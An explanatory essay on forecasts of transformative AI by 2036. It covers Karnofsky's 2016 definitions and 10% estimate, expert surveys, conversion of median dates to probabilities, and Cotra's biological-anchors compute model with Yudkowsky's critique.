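# Could transformative AI be developed by 2036? The estimate and the arguments for and against it

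## What “transformative AI by 2036” means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, defined the term in May 2016, as the organisation prepared to make risks from advanced AI a major priority. He put the chance of such AI being developed within twenty years, or by 2036, at 10% or more, based largely on long private discussions with AI researchers.

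People who argue about that figure are often arguing about different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to differences in definition. Real disagreement remains even when people use the same definition, but differing definitions make it hard to see.

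### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and a detailed one. The rough one is the sentence about the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought it left a lot to judgement, so under the detailed one a system counts if at least one of these descriptions fits it:

- **Science.** It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.
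- **Jobs.** It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or for over half of its wages.
- **AI-centred technology.** It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

"Unaided" describes what the system could do on its own. Karnofsky expected that scientists might well keep working with it, and might get further that way. The jobs description refers to the jobs of 2016, so it doesn't change if automation pushes people into new occupations.

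Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. Observers could check only the jobs description at the time. The other two depend on what people later regard as the main driver of a historical change, so observers in 2036 could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

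Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, found that most newcomers to the phrase “transformative AI” underestimated the change it describes, taking it to mean something like the “fourth industrial revolution” discussed at business conferences. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser 2019) therefore charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the later industrial revolutions. AI that mattered only as much as electrification or the computer would presumably not count as transformative.

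### Development and effect

Muehlhauser's 2016 claim is about the chance that transformative AI “will be developed by 2036”, and he adds that its effects may be more or less settled by then without having happened yet. He compares this to 1810, when the eventual results of the industrial revolution may already have been close to guaranteed, although most of them were decades away. The forecast could therefore turn out to be right even if economic growth, employment and daily life all look fairly ordinary in 2036.

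Sarma and colleagues divide the same process into three stages. First the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms build it into products and routines, and later it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast when its effects will be measurable, so someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software may spread much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months). People disagree about how far the systems of 2026 have progressed through these stages.

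### AGI, HLMI and full automation of labour

Forecasts often use three terms related to transformative AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most loosely defined, so a forecast date for it means little without the definition used. In 2016 Karnofsky used Wikipedia's definition, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They also list definitions based on psychological test batteries, autonomy, or the ability to automate AI research.

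Surveys have defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differently. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) set a higher threshold, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task “better and more cheaply than human workers.” *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 2019 survey with a threshold in between. It required machines collectively to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019, with no condition about cost.

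Full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than humans. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, asking some when this would happen and others the stricter question of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, although the two dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

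Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last, which may have made them think of difficulties. Some respondents may also have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite being told not to. Sarma and colleagues later confused the definitions as well. In one chapter they attach the easier 2014 wording of HLMI to the 2023 result, and in their summary they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly ruled out.

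A hypothetical AI system can do biological research without help, from reading the literature and choosing the questions to directing laboratory robots and interpreting the results. Over some decades, the medicines and materials it develops change life as much as steam power and factories did, so it is transformative AI under the science description. But it cannot drive a lorry, cook in a restaurant or argue a case in court, so it is not AGI under either wording above, it fails every version of HLMI, and it leaves labour a long way from full automation. If it could do nearly all paid work better than the median worker, but at ten times the wage, it would be AGI in the RAND sense and pass the 2019 version of HLMI. It would still fail the 2016 version and the jobs description because of its cost.

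Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be, for the most part, the least restrictive of these terms, because he saw many routes to it that do not require copying most of what a human brain does. A consistent forecaster should therefore usually give transformative AI by 2036 at least as high a probability as HLMI by 2036. There can be exceptions, because the HLMI question is about what is feasible, and a feasible machine would have no transformative effect if nobody built it or governments banned it.

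### How language models are trained and why they improve

Forecasters who do more than survey people mostly start from how developers build AI systems, especially language models. A language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics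 and programming.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in this process. The unit is the FLOP, one basic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the program works out the correction. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. One chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly 19 years to do this, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. Training compute excludes the compute used to run the finished model.

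More compute lets developers train a larger model on more text. A larger model can represent more patterns, and more text contains more of the rare ones, so prediction error falls, and it does so quite regularly. Sarma and colleagues point to measurements from 2020 and 2022 of how performance scales with computing resources, and count them among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. However, forecasters can't tell from a lower error which particular abilities will appear, or when. Algorithmic progress means better methods that get the same performance from less compute, for example through a better network design, cleaner text, or a better balance between model size and the amount of text. Gains from algorithmic progress multiply those from more compute. If a developer uses ten times as much compute and new methods need only a third as much for a given result, the outcome is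 the same as using thirty times the compute with the old methods.

### From a median date to a probability for 2036

Most published forecasts come as a median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Turning that into a probability for 2036 takes an assumption about the other years, and the simplest is that the chance is the same in every year. Call it *h*. The chance that the event has still not happened after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A median of 2047 stated in 2023 means that (1 − *h*)²⁴ = 1/2, which makes *h* about 2.8%. There are 13 years from 2023 to 2036, so:

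P(by 2036) = 1 − (1 − *h*)¹³ = 1 − 2^(−13/24) ≈ 31%

For a median *m* stated in year *s*, the general form is 1 − 2^(−(2036 − *s*)/(*m* − *s*)).

The surveys allow a partial check because they also include the year by which respondents saw a 10% chance. *Are we “trending toward” transformative AI?* (Karnofsky, 2021) gives the 2016 HLMI forecast for 2036 directly.

| Forecast | Asked in | Median | 2036 figure under the rule | Published figures |
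|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | 27% | about 20% by 2036 |
| Full automation of labour | 2016 | 2138 | 11% | 10% by 2036 |
| HLMI | 2023 | 2047 | 31% | 10% by 2027 |
| Full automation of labour | 2023 | 2116 | 9% | 10% by 2037 |

For the 2023 HLMI forecast, a straight line between the published 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 gives 28% by 2036, so the rule is not far off. For the 2016 forecast, the rule is about seven points too high. A newer round of the same survey, conducted in December 2024, moved the HLMI median to 2042 and the full-automation median to 2098, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The rule converts those dates to 37% and 11%.

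A median fixes only one point on a probability curve. Someone who is sure that HLMI will arrive between 2042 and 2052 may have a median of 2047 and see almost no chance of it by 2036. Someone else with the same median may see a 45% chance by 2036, because present methods might be nearly enough, and spread the rest over a century in case they are not. Assuming a constant yearly chance makes HLMI as likely to arrive next year as in any later year, given that it has not arrived before then. That is odd for anyone who thinks several inventions are still missing.

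Published percentiles are better because they come from what respondents said about more than one date. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of year and probability from each person, fitted a smooth curve to them, and averaged the curves. Even so, the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Under the constant-chance rule, those answers imply a 41% and a 23% chance by 2036. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of the median alone. Its summary, which covers the automation of all tasks or occupations, is 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. That puts the chance by 2036 below 20%, well under the 31% implied by the HLMI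 median alone.

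## 2016: the first estimate of at least ten percent

In May 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He called this view moderately robust, meaning that he was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation anyone could carry out would also yield an estimate of at least 10%. He was highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

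We can call the result of that ideal investigation *q*. A person's probability today should equal the average of the values they think *q* could take, weighted by how likely each value is. If, for illustration, "fairly confident" means 70% and "highly confident" means 95%, the lowest average these two statements allow is 0.70 × 10% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 0%, or 7.25%. A best guess of 10% or more therefore also needs some chance that *q* would be well above 10%. Karnofsky included the 1% floor because he thought the probability would not be negligible even if he had misjudged things badly.

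He had reached this view quickly. Nine months earlier, GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, had published an overview titled *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). It called the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) highly uncertain and gave no probability of its own.

### The survey of the most-cited researchers

Karnofsky began with expert surveys because he thought readers would expect them to matter most, but he ended up giving them little weight. Some well-known researchers had said publicly that advanced AI was very far off. Andrew Ng, for example, compared trying to prevent evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky found no systematic argument behind these remarks and preferred a survey to a few quotations.

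The survey he used dates from 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports replies from 170 of about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

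Karnofsky followed Muehlhauser's advice and used only the most-cited authors' answers. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), Muehlhauser objected that respondents to the other surveys mostly weren't AI scientists, or were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or hadn't been selected by an objective rule. The most-cited authors answered as follows.

| Chance of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
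|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

Interpolating linearly between the survey's 10% and 50% dates for HLMI gives a probability of about 28% by 2036 using the medians and 12% using the means. Both figures are above 10%, and Karnofsky thought HLMI was mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI. The means are later because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none before the survey. The averages also exclude anyone who answered "never", as 28 of the 170 respondents did for the 90% date.

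Only 29 of the 100 authors replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote at one of the conferences, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. If sceptics in general stayed away, the dates are too early. To test for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer. Two did, and both gave earlier dates than the group's mean and median. This is mildly reassuring, but two replies are far too few to settle the matter. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not make well-founded predictions.

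Karnofsky's main complaint was that people answer such surveys off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. He thought their dates could be too early, because people who study AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, or too late, because they may project past progress forward without allowing for the money and researchers then entering the field. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $500 million, and backers had committed $1 billion to OpenAI. A survey average also gives researchers who are pursuing a very general method the same weight as everyone else, so if one such method is about to work, the average will miss it.

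Another approach was to ask when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. The answers Muehlhauser collected ranged from "already", at about $3 an hour, to some time between 2042 and 2087. Estimates of how much the brain computes differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched the processing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that could survive on its own outdoors. Hardware trends and expert opinion gave similar dates, but Muehlhauser didn't treat them as independent evidence, because well-known hardware forecasts may have influenced the experts. His own 70% interval for the arrival of HLMI ran from 10 to 120 years, and he thought he might just as easily have said 15 to 90.

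Karnofsky concluded very little from the hardware estimates, because matching the brain's processing power wouldn't show that anyone knew how to use it. But if the trends had clearly shown that such hardware was several decades away, he would have thought quite differently about whether transformative AI could be developed within twenty years.

### Deep learning up to 2016

His more important evidence was technical progress in deep learning, which fits large networks of adjustable numbers to data and had recently overtaken older methods in several fields. Daniel Dewey, who had surveyed the field for Open Philanthropy, drew up a list of results, and the organisation's technical advisers helped choose those that had impressed or surprised AI researchers. They left out self-driving cars and IBM's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which had impressed mainly outsiders.

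- **Images.** In the ImageNet competition, programs label photographs, and an answer counts as an error if the right label is not among the program's top five. The best team's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, against 5.1% for a trained person. The largest step came in 2012, when a deep network cut the error by 9.4 percentage points in a year. About three points had been typical.
- **Speech.** On a standard set of recorded telephone calls, transcription error fell from about 24% to 16% in 2011, when researchers switched to deep networks, and to about 8% by 2015.
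- **Atari.** In 2015 a single method learned to play many Atari video games at about human level without adjustments for each game, although the developers trained a separate copy for each one.
- **Go.** DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional in eight games out of ten in October 2015. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four out of five the following March.

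Each result was narrow. The image classifiers failed on pictures very different from the competition photographs, and Karnofsky acknowledged that AlphaGo's win might be unsurprising given the hardware and money behind it. He found the results interesting because researchers had used roughly the same approach each time.

Many people assume that every intellectual activity needs its own method. On this view, a machine scientist would need separate algorithms for reading papers, picking good questions, designing experiments and handling equipment, and researchers would have to invent them one by one over a long time. Others suspect that the brain reuses a few algorithms with minor changes, so that a few general methods could produce rapid progress on many tasks at once. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view. Most past progress had come from specialised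 methods, but deep learning was some evidence for general ones. He considered it a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope would be enough for transformative AI.

### The list of open problems

To judge how plausible that possibility was, Karnofsky relied on three fairly junior AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Over several months they drew up a document of “core open problems”, kinds of reasoning that people can do and that seem important, but that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. Three more early-career researchers joined them at a meeting in Open Philanthropy's offices, and all six kept revising the document.

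Karnofsky didn't publish the list, but he concluded from it that the number of problems was not clearly large, and that several might share a solution or be solved by further improvements in deep learning. He thought none clearly required many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or new discoveries about the brain. Unsupervised learning, or learning from data that no person has labelled, might prove hard enough to slow the whole field dramatically, but he saw no reason to be confident that it would. Taken together, the contributors' personal estimates suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

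He gave this exercise the most weight because the researchers had divided the question into parts, argued about each at length, and only then estimated a probability, a process the surveys lacked. He knew of nobody else with up-to-date technical knowledge who was willing to spend that much time on speculative work that would do little for their career. He defined robustness in terms of a maximally thorough investigation, and their view was also the closest thing he had to the result of one.

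The private discussions gave him a reason not to discount a survey he distrusted. They did not raise the number, because the survey had already implied a probability above 10%. He wrote that without these discussions, the surveys and hardware trends would not have justified his view.

### Earlier forecasts of human-level AI

People often object to estimates like this because AI researchers have been wrong before. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reviewed the original predictions and found that overconfidence peaked from 1956 to about 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would cause an explosion of scientific progress around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially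 solved within a generation.

Some of the most famous examples of early overoptimism about AI are weaker evidence than they seem. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but the passage is about which jobs people would still do best. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. He denied having said it, and the article has errors throughout, including giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

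After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Investment boomed again in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement was mainly about expert systems, commercial programs that reproduced specialists' decisions in one narrow area. By then, senior researchers were warning one another not to oversell the field.

Karnofsky replied that this amounts to at least one false alarm, not a long series of them. He conceded that he and his colleagues might well have believed the optimists of the 1960s. He therefore discounted researchers' forecasts somewhat but saw no reason for an extreme discount.

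That seems right but incomplete. One failed wave is a small sample, and the early optimists mostly predicted success outright, while Karnofsky gave odds of at least one in ten. But the history also gives a reason to be wary of relying on insiders. Dreyfus, who refused to fill in the survey, had published a critique of AI methods in 1965 that the field hardly answered. Muehlhauser judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that he would have found it persuasive at the time, but could not be sure that he would even have read it.

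Karnofsky's reply also doesn't address how forecasts tend to move later as time passes. Müller and Bostrom mention that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when they are made. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner looks reckless and anything later looks overconfident. Judging by eye from a chart of past forecasts, he thought the median had moved later by about one year per calendar year. If the most-cited authors were defaulting to such a range, their dates contain very little information. Going through the problems one at a time makes this habit less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

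### The burden of proof

Another objection is that transformative AI would be so extraordinary that nobody should give it a substantial probability without very strong evidence. Karnofsky accepted this up to a point, but noted that the agricultural revolution happened within the last 10,000 years and the industrial revolution within the last 300. Each sped up innovation, which arguably made another transition more likely. He also said that he had met very few people who thought transformative AI highly unlikely within the next few centuries.

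Two transitions in 10,000 years is a rate of roughly 0.4% per twenty years, and one in 300 years is between 6% and 7%. Both are below 10%, so the historical record shows only that such events are not extremely rare. The long-range forecasts support his estimate better. If there is a 90% chance within 200 years, as the survey implied, and every year carries the same risk, the chance in the first twenty years is 1 − 0.1^(20/200), or about 21%. Anyone who accepts the 90% but puts the first twenty years below 10% has to believe that transformative AI is much less likely to arrive in the early decades than in the later ones. That is reasonable if several hard inventions are missing, so the argument depends again on the list of open problems.

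### Pascal's Mugging

Karnofsky had spent years criticising an argument that looked much like his own. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number is large enough, a simple expected-value calculation favours paying. Karnofsky recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that some supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with dangerous AI, had similarly argued to him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity to donate to. The institute itself rejected this reasoning, and Karnofsky (2014) called it invalid in an email discussion that the institute published.

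He had set out his reasons in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose experience suggests that the value of a typical action is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone now claims that a particular action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. Bayes's rule, the standard way of combining prior knowledge with new evidence, weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

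Adjusted value = (0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*X*²) / (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X* / (*X*² + 1)

A claimed value of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. The more extravagant an unsupported claim is, the less it should count. (Amodei, later one of the three advisers, wrote up the general form of this adjustment for GiveWell.)

In 2016 Karnofsky still held that a probability should not be called reasonably high just because no one can prove it is very low. He thought his new estimate was different because it came from an investigation that could have led to a lower one. The estimate would have been lower if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, if the advisers had given lower odds, or if the surveys had shown a much later date for a 10% chance. He did not expect it to fall below 10% without at least another six to twelve months of work.

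He gave lower odds to some other advances that an outsider might think about as likely as transformative AI. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years at 5% or less. He gave the same odds to a broad-spectrum cancer drug reaching the market in that time and being as effective as Gleevec, a drug known for its unusually strong effect. For cultured meat, he could name several difficult steps, some of which would involve slow experiments and regulatory approval, but he could name no comparable obstacle for AI.

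The reply works against the charge that he was acting on a tiny probability. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, warns that people sometimes misapply the term to cases with high stakes, whatever their probability. The reply is a less complete answer to his own 2011 argument, which was about rough estimates as well as small probabilities. The value of a grant to reduce AI risk depends on when transformative AI arrives, how dangerous it would be, and how much the money would help. A well-investigated 10% improves only the estimate of the first factor, and the other two were at least as uncertain.

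### How much the private discussions can support

The weakest part of Karnofsky's case was its reliance on many undocumented conversations. He acknowledged this and did not expect the post to convince outsiders. He wrote that to share his confidence, a reader would have to become an expert or build similar trust in experts of their own. The post gives no individual probabilities or list of problems, so nobody outside the group could check whether the list was complete or whether the advisers were well calibrated.

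He acknowledged that the advisers were also his friends, came from the same movement, and were not a representative sample of researchers. He and his colleagues discussed their conclusions with a significant number of other AI researchers and saw few signs that the conclusions were clearly unreasonable. That is an easy test to pass, especially in confidential and often hurried conversations. Six people who already talk to one another and share an intellectual background may amount to little more than one or two independent opinions.

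Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. This supports Karnofsky's judgement of them, since they understood where the field was heading well enough to help take it there. But people who go on to found an AI company probably had unusually high hopes for deep learning to begin with, so they would tend to give higher odds than equally competent colleagues. They had no stake in Anthropic in 2016, so any bias then more likely came from enthusiasm than from money.

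He singled out unsupervised learning as a problem that might slow progress, but researchers have since largely solved it for text. The ImageNet programs learned from photographs that people had labelled by hand, but the main stage of a language model's training needs no such labels, because the model learns to predict each next word, which is already in the text. The same training also gave one kind of system a usable ability to translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs, much as one would expect under the hypothesis of a few general methods.

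Karnofsky also mentioned that researchers had struggled to integrate symbolic and logical reasoning into deep learning. Training language models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable solutions has since overcome much of that difficulty. Physical skills have improved more slowly. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* finds that progress was faster than researchers had forecast in text generation and coding, but slower in robotics and game playing.

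## 2020 to 2022: estimates from the brain's computing power

In 2016, Karnofsky set aside forecasts of brain-scale hardware because people might not know how to use it. Deep learning weakens that objection because developers train a system instead of writing it. A forecaster can therefore ask how much computation it would take to train a machine with a person's abilities, and when somebody could pay for it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked on this question for about a year and posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* for comment in September 2020. She warned that the numbers were still changing and did not yet represent the organisation's view. People usually call her method biological anchors, or Bio Anchors.

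Cotra asked in which year a developer could afford the compute to train a transformative model, meaning a single model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. Developers might need some years after that date to build the model, or they might reach transformative AI sooner by a cheaper route. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, suggests treating her answer as a soft upper bound, because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to get transformative AI. Most of the parameter values below come from Epoch AI's guide to her report, *Grokking Bioanchors*, which draws on detailed feedback from Cotra.

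### The calculation

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Do this several times, using a different comparison with biology each time, and spread each estimate over a wide range.
2. Weight the estimates and combine them into one probability distribution.
3. For each later year, lower the requirement to allow for algorithmic progress.
4. For the same year, multiply the FLOP that a dollar buys by the most anyone would spend on a training run.
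5. Read off the share of the distribution that falls below this product. That share is the probability that training a transformative model is affordable by that year.

The comparisons in the first step are the anchors.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10³² | 15% |
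| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, 1,000 to 1 million seconds per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, 1 million to 1 billion seconds per data point | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to all of these estimates being far too low. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

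The evolution figure comes from a very rough count. Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. If neurons first appeared about 600 million years ago, a total of 10⁴¹ operations implies about 5,000 operations per second per animal. She raised the lifetime figure from about 10²⁷ because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A figure that low also implied a substantial chance that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, would already be transformative.

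For the three horizon anchors, which have 65% of the weight between them, the calculation is:

Training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second, which for text is three or four words. Cotra took the first factor from estimates of the brain's computing power and assumed a transformative model would need to be about ten times the size of a brain, to allow for artificial networks being less efficient. She estimated the number of data points from the model's size, using measurements of how existing networks improve with more data.

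The middle factor, which she called the effective horizon length, is the hardest to estimate. It is how much data a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, the horizon is about a second. For running a research project, it might be months, and each of the trillions of data points would then take months of computation. However, many long tasks break down into short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without training on whole essays. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that technical reviewers found the treatment of this factor the most contentious part of the analysis.

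The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, because a genome is small, and therefore needs far fewer data points. But it needs a long horizon, because a genome's success becomes clear only after the animal has lived with it.

### The short-horizon anchor, worked through

Start with the requirement of 10³² FLOP. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two to three years, so take 2.5. She put the 2020 price at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with the number doubling every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years. Suppose, for illustration, that it is $1 billion in 2025. After *t* years from 2020:

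FLOP required = 10³² × 2^(−*t*/2.5)

FLOP affordable = 10¹⁷ × 2^(*t*/2.5) × 10⁹ × 2^((*t*−5)/2)

The two are equal when 2^(1.3*t* − 2.5) = 10⁶, which gives *t* ≈ 17, or 2037. By then a dollar buys about 120 times as much computation as in 2020, the requirement is 120 times smaller, and the largest run costs roughly $70 billion, which is below Cotra's spending limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also limited the fall in prices to a factor of a million and set a different limit on algorithmic improvement for each anchor. A tight limit on algorithmic improvement would push the date back.

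On these numbers, about half of the short-horizon anchor's 15% and most of the lifetime anchor's 5% fall before 2037. Together they add up to nearly 12%, not counting the lower ends of the other ranges.

### The result for 2036

Cotra summarized her estimate as a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Under the constant yearly chance described earlier, a median of 2050 stated in 2020 would mean a 31% chance by 2036. Her figure is about half that because the computing power affordable in the early years would be enough in only a small part of her distribution. She thought the model probably overstated the chance in the near term, when regulation or some other unforeseen bottleneck could get in the way. She thought it understated the chance in the distant future, since researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

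Karnofsky summarised the Bio Anchors output as a chance of transformative AI of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In *AI Timelines* (2021), he drew on several methods to give his own estimates of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He now used "transformative AI" mainly to mean systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He suspected that the Bio Anchors dates were too late, especially because of the treatment of horizon length, but he preferred to be cautious with such a large claim.

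The estimate for 2036 had barely changed since 2016, but the case for it was much easier to inspect. Cotra's model was public, unlike the list of open problems behind the first estimate, so anyone who disagreed with an input could change it and see the effect on the result.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that an engineered mind will use computation differently from a brain, so counting the brain's operations is no basis for estimating how many the machine will need. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with that much power. He also noted that Cotra's median, 30 years away, fitted forecasters'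 old habit of putting AGI a few decades off.

He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because if the known methods wouldn't produce it until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before then. Such a discovery might not resemble a steady fall in cost.

Karnofsky's answer to sceptics is the title of his 2021 article, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If brute force would be enough by some date, a cleverer method can only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky's argument therefore weakens the median as a best guess, but it gives no reason to lower the probability for 2036 and, if anything, is a reason to raise it.

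This reply works only if brute force would be enough. Karnofsky accepted that developers need more than computing power, and that it might be too hard to set up training so that a model gets a huge number of tries at something like original science. People also told him that machines trained by trial and error only recognise patterns and would never really understand anything, but he doubted that the distinction was deep. He argued that even if some breakthrough is missing, the model's dates are too early only if researchers can't make that breakthrough within decades, with plenty of money and talent available. That argument is reasonable for 2055 but weaker for 2036, which was then 15 years away.

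Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, weakly defended the anchors themselves in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022). He thought the comparison with the brain was informative if natural and artificial devices usually come within a few orders of magnitude of each other in efficiency, and if computing power drives progress fairly reliably. Given both assumptions, he wrote of the report, “I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it.”

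The first assumption has little support beyond an eight-page comparison of natural and man-made devices. One defender of Bio Anchors, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), said he would trust the comparison more if somebody settled which measures of performance count, added more devices, and checked whether the gap between nature and engineering looked the same in 1950 or 2000. He considered the method flawed but better than any other that people have tried for predicting AI timelines.

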